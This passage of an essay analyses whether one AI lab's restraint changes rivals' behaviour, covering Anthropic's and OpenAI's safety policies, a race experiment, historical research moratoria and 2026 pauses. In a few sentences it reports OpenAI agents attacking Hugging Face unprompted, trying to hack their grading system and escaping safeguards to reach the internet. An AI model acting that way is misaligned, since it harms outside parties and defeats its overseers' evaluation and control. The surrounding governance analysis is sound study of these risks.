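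The version in force since July 2026 contains two commitments to delay that depend on what competitors do. Both apply to models that can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that are likely to be the cause of a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay, using up its lead if necessary, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This resembles the conditional rule, except that Anthropic's restraint depends on rivals being unable to go on rather than on their choosing to stop.

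The other commitment is the conditional rule in its strict form. If strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary. A single careless competitor or a lack of evidence releases it from this commitment. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know whether either situation applies and will have to use its judgment. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

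The remaining case is the one at the centre of the inefficacy objection, in which a less careful rival is close behind. Anthropic may then continue by arguing that its systems add relatively little to the risk others already impose. This is close to the careful-lab rule, with some checks added. The company must publish a comparison of its precautions with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and a trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report that contains it. These checks make it harder for a lab to judge itself too favourably, although most of the people doing the checking belong to the lab.

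Mowshowitz describes the change less kindly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that Anthropic is no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models if someone else released one first. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is more sympathetic. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep. But GovAI also worries that other companies will treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The conditional rule would then lead each lab to relax its restraint because another had.

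OpenAI had adopted a condition of this kind earlier in its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. From April 2025, a clause let the company relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI had to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The trigger comes from the conditional rule, and the requirement to keep stronger safeguards comes from the careful-lab rule.

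Suppose all five labs had this clause, and their safeguards scored 8 out of 10. If one of them released a dangerous system with safeguards that scored 3, the other four could each drop to 4 and still be more careful than that rival. Each might say that its own drop added little to the overall risk, just as each lab in a race can say that its restraint would change nothing. The least careful developer would then set the standard for everyone, which is what Anthropic fears will happen if careful labs pause.

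The clause may not stay in the framework, which OpenAI is rewriting. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company announced the rewrite in August, after one of its unreleased models broke into another company's systems during testing. Some of OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% extra computing power, so a clause that let it match a rival that spends less on safeguards could be worth a lot of money.

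Both companies have also held back for reasons that had little to do with their rivals' safeguards. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest frontier run on hold after finding that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that the model had reached this level and so needed stronger safeguards. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. These pauses are much smaller than SURA requires, but the companies didn't wait for everyone else to agree.

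Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the careful-lab rule as a description of his strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company's "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition for staff and customers to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he also argues against stopping, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is the careful-lab rule applied to countries.

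Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. He doesn't make this promise conditional on what rivals do. If the company lost that belief while a reckless competitor was about to overtake it, his promise would require it to stop, but its written policy would not.

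## Whether restraint in fact changes what rivals do

The second premise of the inefficacy objection is a prediction that rivals will go on and that the risk will be the same whether or not one lab holds back. No moral theory can show whether this is true, because it depends on what executives, investors, researchers and governments do when a lab stops.

Restraint could lower the risk even if no rival copied it. If the lab is ahead, the next dangerous system arrives later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were so weak that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A lab that slows down can also move staff and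 money to safety research, and if it publishes the results, they help whoever builds the next system.

Other benefits depend on how people react. According to *A frontier AI company should shut down*, policymakers would struggle to ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that declared its product too dangerous to build. At least three AI companies have said something like "maybe we'd slow down, but the others will plow ahead". If one of them stopped, the others would have one fewer rival to cite as a reason for not slowing down.

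Restraint can also fail for commercial reasons. Customers who lose one chatbot will buy another, and researchers who want to train frontier models will join a company that still trains them. The trailing labs then catch up, perhaps with the help of people the careful lab trained.

### How likely the others must be to follow

The backfire version of the five-lab example shows how much following it takes to make up for these losses. The risk is 20% if the careful lab goes on and 22% if it alone holds back. Suppose all four rivals will go on if the careful lab does. If it holds back, there is a chance q that all four follow, which removes the risk, and otherwise none of them does. The risk after holding back is then 22 × (1 − q), which is below 20 when:

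q > 2/22, or about 9.1%

So the lab can be 90% sure that nobody will follow and still lower the risk by stopping. If there is already some chance of a joint pause while the lab stays in the race, stopping has to raise that chance enough to lower the risk. A 10% chance, for example, has to rise to about 18%.

The break-even point also depends on how much stopping raises the risk if rivals don't follow. If stopping alone raises a 20% risk by h percentage points, the chance that everyone follows must exceed h/(20 + h). If the lab's best engineers all left for its most reckless competitor, for example, and the risk rose to 25% instead of 22%, the break-even point would be 20%.

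The four rivals may decide separately. If so, each has to be at least 36% likely to follow for the careful lab to lower the risk by stopping. That is a demanding condition, because the risk stays at 20% if even one rival goes on.

### Two players in a race

Nobody can run an experiment on frontier labs, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports one with 338 people. Participants played in pairs, each choosing between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved a player one step along the track, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

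A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback, which was more likely the more often they had chosen Unsafe. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to what their opponent had just done. In a regression on 2,888 decisions, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice in the next round by about 1.8. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, the chance rises to about 65%.

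The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it stopped being significant when the researchers left first-round choices out of the model. Being ahead didn't make players more careful if they had just chosen Unsafe.

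Suppose labs respond to each other as strongly as these players did, and each rival is 90% likely to go on if the lab goes on. If the lab holds back, that probability falls to 83% (the odds fall from 9:1 to about 4.9:1). The table shows how many points of risk the lab would then remove by holding back. Negative numbers mean that holding back adds risk.

| Version | Rivals don't react | Rivals react like the players |
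|---|---|---|
| Graded | 4 | 5.1 |
| Threshold | 0.97 | 2.7 |
| Replacement | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| Backfire, careful lab | −1.31 | −0.93 |

The reaction nearly triples the benefit in the threshold version. In the replacement version it multiplies the benefit by eight, but the result is still tiny. In the backfire version the careful lab still does harm by stopping. The table leaves out the possibility that rivals go on to copy one another, which would help further.

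These figures don't deserve much weight. The researchers didn't assign the opponent's moves at random, so both players may have been reacting to something earlier in the race. Recklessness in the experiment also put only the winner's own winnings at risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill the losers of the race too. That difference might make labs more careful than the players, or keener to win if each trusts only itself.

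Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which strategies that earn more become more common. With strong selection, players who always chose Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10%. At 60%, the most successful strategy opened with Unsafe and then responded to the opponent. At 90%, it opened with Safe and then responded. Starting with restraint therefore worked best only when recklessness was very dangerous to the reckless player. But the version of the model that best fitted the real players included a lot of random behaviour, and in that version no strategy dominated so clearly.

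### Physicists and biologists

Nuclear physicists tried this kind of restraint in 1939. In February, Leo Szilard asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris not to publish on whether splitting uranium released extra neutrons, because a chain reaction might make a bomb possible. Szilard and Enrico Fermi held back their own papers in New York, but published them after the Paris group refused and published. One refusal had been enough to end the restraint, as in the replacement version. Within days of a second French paper in April, two German chemists wrote to their war ministry about a possible nuclear explosive. In 1940, with Europe at war, American physicists did agree to withhold fission papers, but they continued the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the subject had vanished from American journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and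 wrote to Stalin.

Biologists had more success in 1974. Paul Berg had postponed a plan in 1971 to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into bacteria, after colleagues warned him of the danger. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety rules in February 1975. But Berg's group had an easier task than an AI lab would. A rival who ignored the moratorium would have gained a publication rather than a trillion-dollar market. The people asking for the pause also included several of those best placed to do the experiments, governments paid for most of the research, and the pause lasted about seven months.

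### Nine hours in September

The closest thing to a test with real AI companies came in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow down for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. The agents had also tried to hack into the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet.

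He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed at once to giving evaluators this access but left the other two steps for later, so it had not yet promised to slow down alone.

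*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records the replies to the essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI lab, had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but an hour later he wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct and the details needed working through.

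The replies came quickly and mentioned Amodei by name, so his essay almost certainly prompted them. It is much harder to say whether it changed anyone's plans. Altman had told Fortune the day before that OpenAI wouldn't go public that year because it had too much safety work to do, so he was already moving in this direction. The Hugging Face attack had caused widespread alarm, and employees of the labs had already published their open letter on pacing the frontier. Congress was also restless 51 days before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. All the companies faced that pressure, so they might have called for a slowdown that autumn even if Amodei had written nothing.

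Amodei's motives are also open to question. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race would suit the leader if everyone slowed by the same amount. But that makes the others' agreement more surprising, since it would leave them behind. Perhaps they believed what they were saying, or thought they would lose nothing by agreeing.

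David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, everyone would know they were seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. He and other critics also argued that slowing down would let China catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, and that if they slow down by more, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

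The agreement also led to a lawsuit. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

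Whatever the courts decide, the suit makes conditional restraint awkward for the labs. A company that slows down for its own reasons runs fairly little risk under competition law. But one that publicly offers to slow down if its rivals do, as conditional restraint requires, may look as if it is inviting them to collude. Fear of antitrust law therefore gives a lab some reason to act alone and its rivals an excuse not to respond.

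### A six-week delay

Anthropic slowed down modestly in November. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks from its planned November start. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to projects that include alignment. Amodei said the company needed time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, the files that contain the trained model.

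Anthropic's CEO announced the delay in model training on 30 November. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that he stressed no security incident had prompted it. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it in research to improve later models.

Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that OpenAI published its own essay within hours. In that essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that they want the labs to agree on these limits and put safeguards in place before each step up. But they also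 think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Lotz describes shared standards and limits that would change over time, rather than a matching delay.

The order of events gives little support to the idea that Anthropic led and OpenAI followed. In September, two months before Anthropic's delay, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet. One could just as easily say that Anthropic followed OpenAI. Each company also had its own reasons to act. OpenAI had an incident to deal with, and a company that worries about thieves stealing its model weights has a selfish reason to improve its security.

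An essay that appears a few hours after a rival's announcement also provides little evidence about the effect of the delay itself. Altman and Brockman may well have written most of it beforehand. And Anthropic announced its delay on the last day of the month in which pretraining should have begun, so rivals had little time to react to the delay's first few weeks.

Stronger evidence would be a rival that made a sacrifice because Anthropic had gone first, such as putting off a training run it was ready to start. Outsiders might not recognise this, because labs keep their training schedules private and a company that is short of chips can describe the delay as caution. Embedded evaluators, which are part of Amodei's plan, could help by confirming whether a lab that says it has slowed down really has. In his November essay, Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and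 that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments for AI companies, advocated similar steps across the industry. The accord is a better example of one lab's proposal spreading than the exchange of essays, though the government had its own reasons to want inspectors.

Amodei offers another kind of evidence that rivals respond to example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't give numbers or name the practices, and he has an obvious interest in believing that his strategy works. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this a cool dynamic but worries that candidates may cite a practice because they want to fit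 in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

Even if the account is accurate, it concerns practices that a company can adopt while racing. Competition for staff can lead a rival to publish safety research, but it is unlikely to lead one to stop, because a company that has stopped is no longer trying to hire the same people. Amodei admits that his approach works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, since even the best available practices are woefully inadequate. If he is right, evidence that rivals copy Anthropic is also evidence that they would race less if Anthropic raced less.

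For now, the delay's most certain benefit is the extra safety work by more than 100 people, which doesn't depend on what any rival does. The six weeks themselves are harder to value. They are about a ninth of the year that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, and a large part of the two-month joint lead that *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) gives as one example of what careful companies might have to use.

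### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving's conditional pause would go further than this without depending entirely on rivals. Under his plan, a lab stops frontier training, reassigns the staff, and resumes if nobody follows. Irving published the plan three days after Alexander's attack on unilateral stopping, and says Alexander attacked a straw man.

Irving thinks one company can pause alone more easily than several can agree on a joint pause, because it can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects. Companies negotiating a joint pause have to agree on what counts as capabilities research before anyone stops. Under Irving's plan, the first company would later work with other companies and countries to adapt and strengthen its definition.

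The plan also makes failure less harmful. Suppose that in the backfire version a permanent exit adds 2 points of risk, while a failed pause that ends after a few months adds only 0.2, because the lab loses a little of its lead and then rejoins the race. Pausing then lowers the risk if the chance that everyone follows is more than 0.2/20.2, or about 1%. A lab that keeps selling its existing models and improving its products also has less reason to fear losing customers, though some capabilities researchers would probably still leave.

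But a short pause may persuade fewer people than a permanent closure, because a company that closes for good gives up everything it has, which is hard to dismiss as a stunt. A rival that doubts the sincerity of a temporary pause can keep training for three months and see what the company does.

On the other hand, the condition gives rivals a reason to join that a permanent exit doesn't. A rival that keeps training after the careful lab leaves for good has one fewer competitor. If the lab will return unless others stop, the rival has to choose between a joint pause and the same race as before. A company that would like to win but dreads a close race might refuse to follow a permanent exit and still agree to a joint pause.

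Alexander prefers to get the agreement first and pause afterwards. Irving objects that a company would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, but his own plan doesn't entirely avoid that problem. After a few months, the lab has to decide whether the others have followed, and the evidence may be just as ambiguous. One rival might have cancelled a large run while hiring more researchers, and another might have promised to pause once it had finished its current model. But the lab would already be holding back when it made this decision, so any hesitation would prolong the pause instead of preventing it.

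Anthropic's delay resembles this plan in that the company acted alone, chose its own terms and moved people to alignment. But Amodei gave January as the earliest date for restarting, and he didn't say that the delay would last longer if other companies joined in. This difference matters most for changing what rivals do, because a rival that stopped in December would have had no assurance that Anthropic would stay stopped. So if no rival follows, we won't learn much about whether Irving's pause would work.

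### Closing the company

*A frontier AI company should shut down* makes the much more drastic proposal that one frontier company, no matter which, close for good with a public warning. The essay concedes that this probably wouldn't lead other companies to slow down or governments to regulate. It argues that closing is still better than racing ahead while doing a little safety research, since the companies themselves say that competition keeps them from slowing down, and there is no reason to expect less competition later.

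A commenter imagines that if the company closed on a Monday, a rival chief executive would announce on Tuesday that AI had become so powerful that a competitor had shut itself down, that his own firm had a new safety technique, and that investors should buy in now. That would leave the race to "an unscrupulous liar" instead of someone with enough scruples to close.

This is a serious objection, because a warning that a technology could end the world also advertises its power. The rival can also raise money the same week, while a legislature may need months to pass a law. But the speech would be public, and it might help the case for regulation. A politician who has just heard one company say that the technology could kill everyone may not be reassured to hear the next one ask for investment. The outcome probably depends on how frightened people already are. Another commenter thinks closing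 might work only when there are other visible signs of danger, a condition better met after the Hugging Face attack than before it.

Closing a company may also fail to stop its work. One commenter claims that OpenAI's board already tried to shut the company down and failed. That exaggerates what happened in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within days. If a board shut down a lab whose employees wanted to continue, many of them could do the same work for a competitor. One commenter expects the government to demand the closed company's models, chips and research for national security and hand them to whoever has the best political connections. The essay's author thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that this wouldn't happen, but hasn't thought about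 it much.

These problems make closing a bigger gamble than pausing. If the staff and chips went to the most reckless rival and the risk rose to 30%, the chance that everyone else stopped would have to be more than a third to offset the increase. Several people in the discussion therefore prefer that a company stop building bigger models but keep selling the ones it has. This would shock investors less, but the company would keep its customers and could pay its researchers to work on safety for as long as they were willing to stay.
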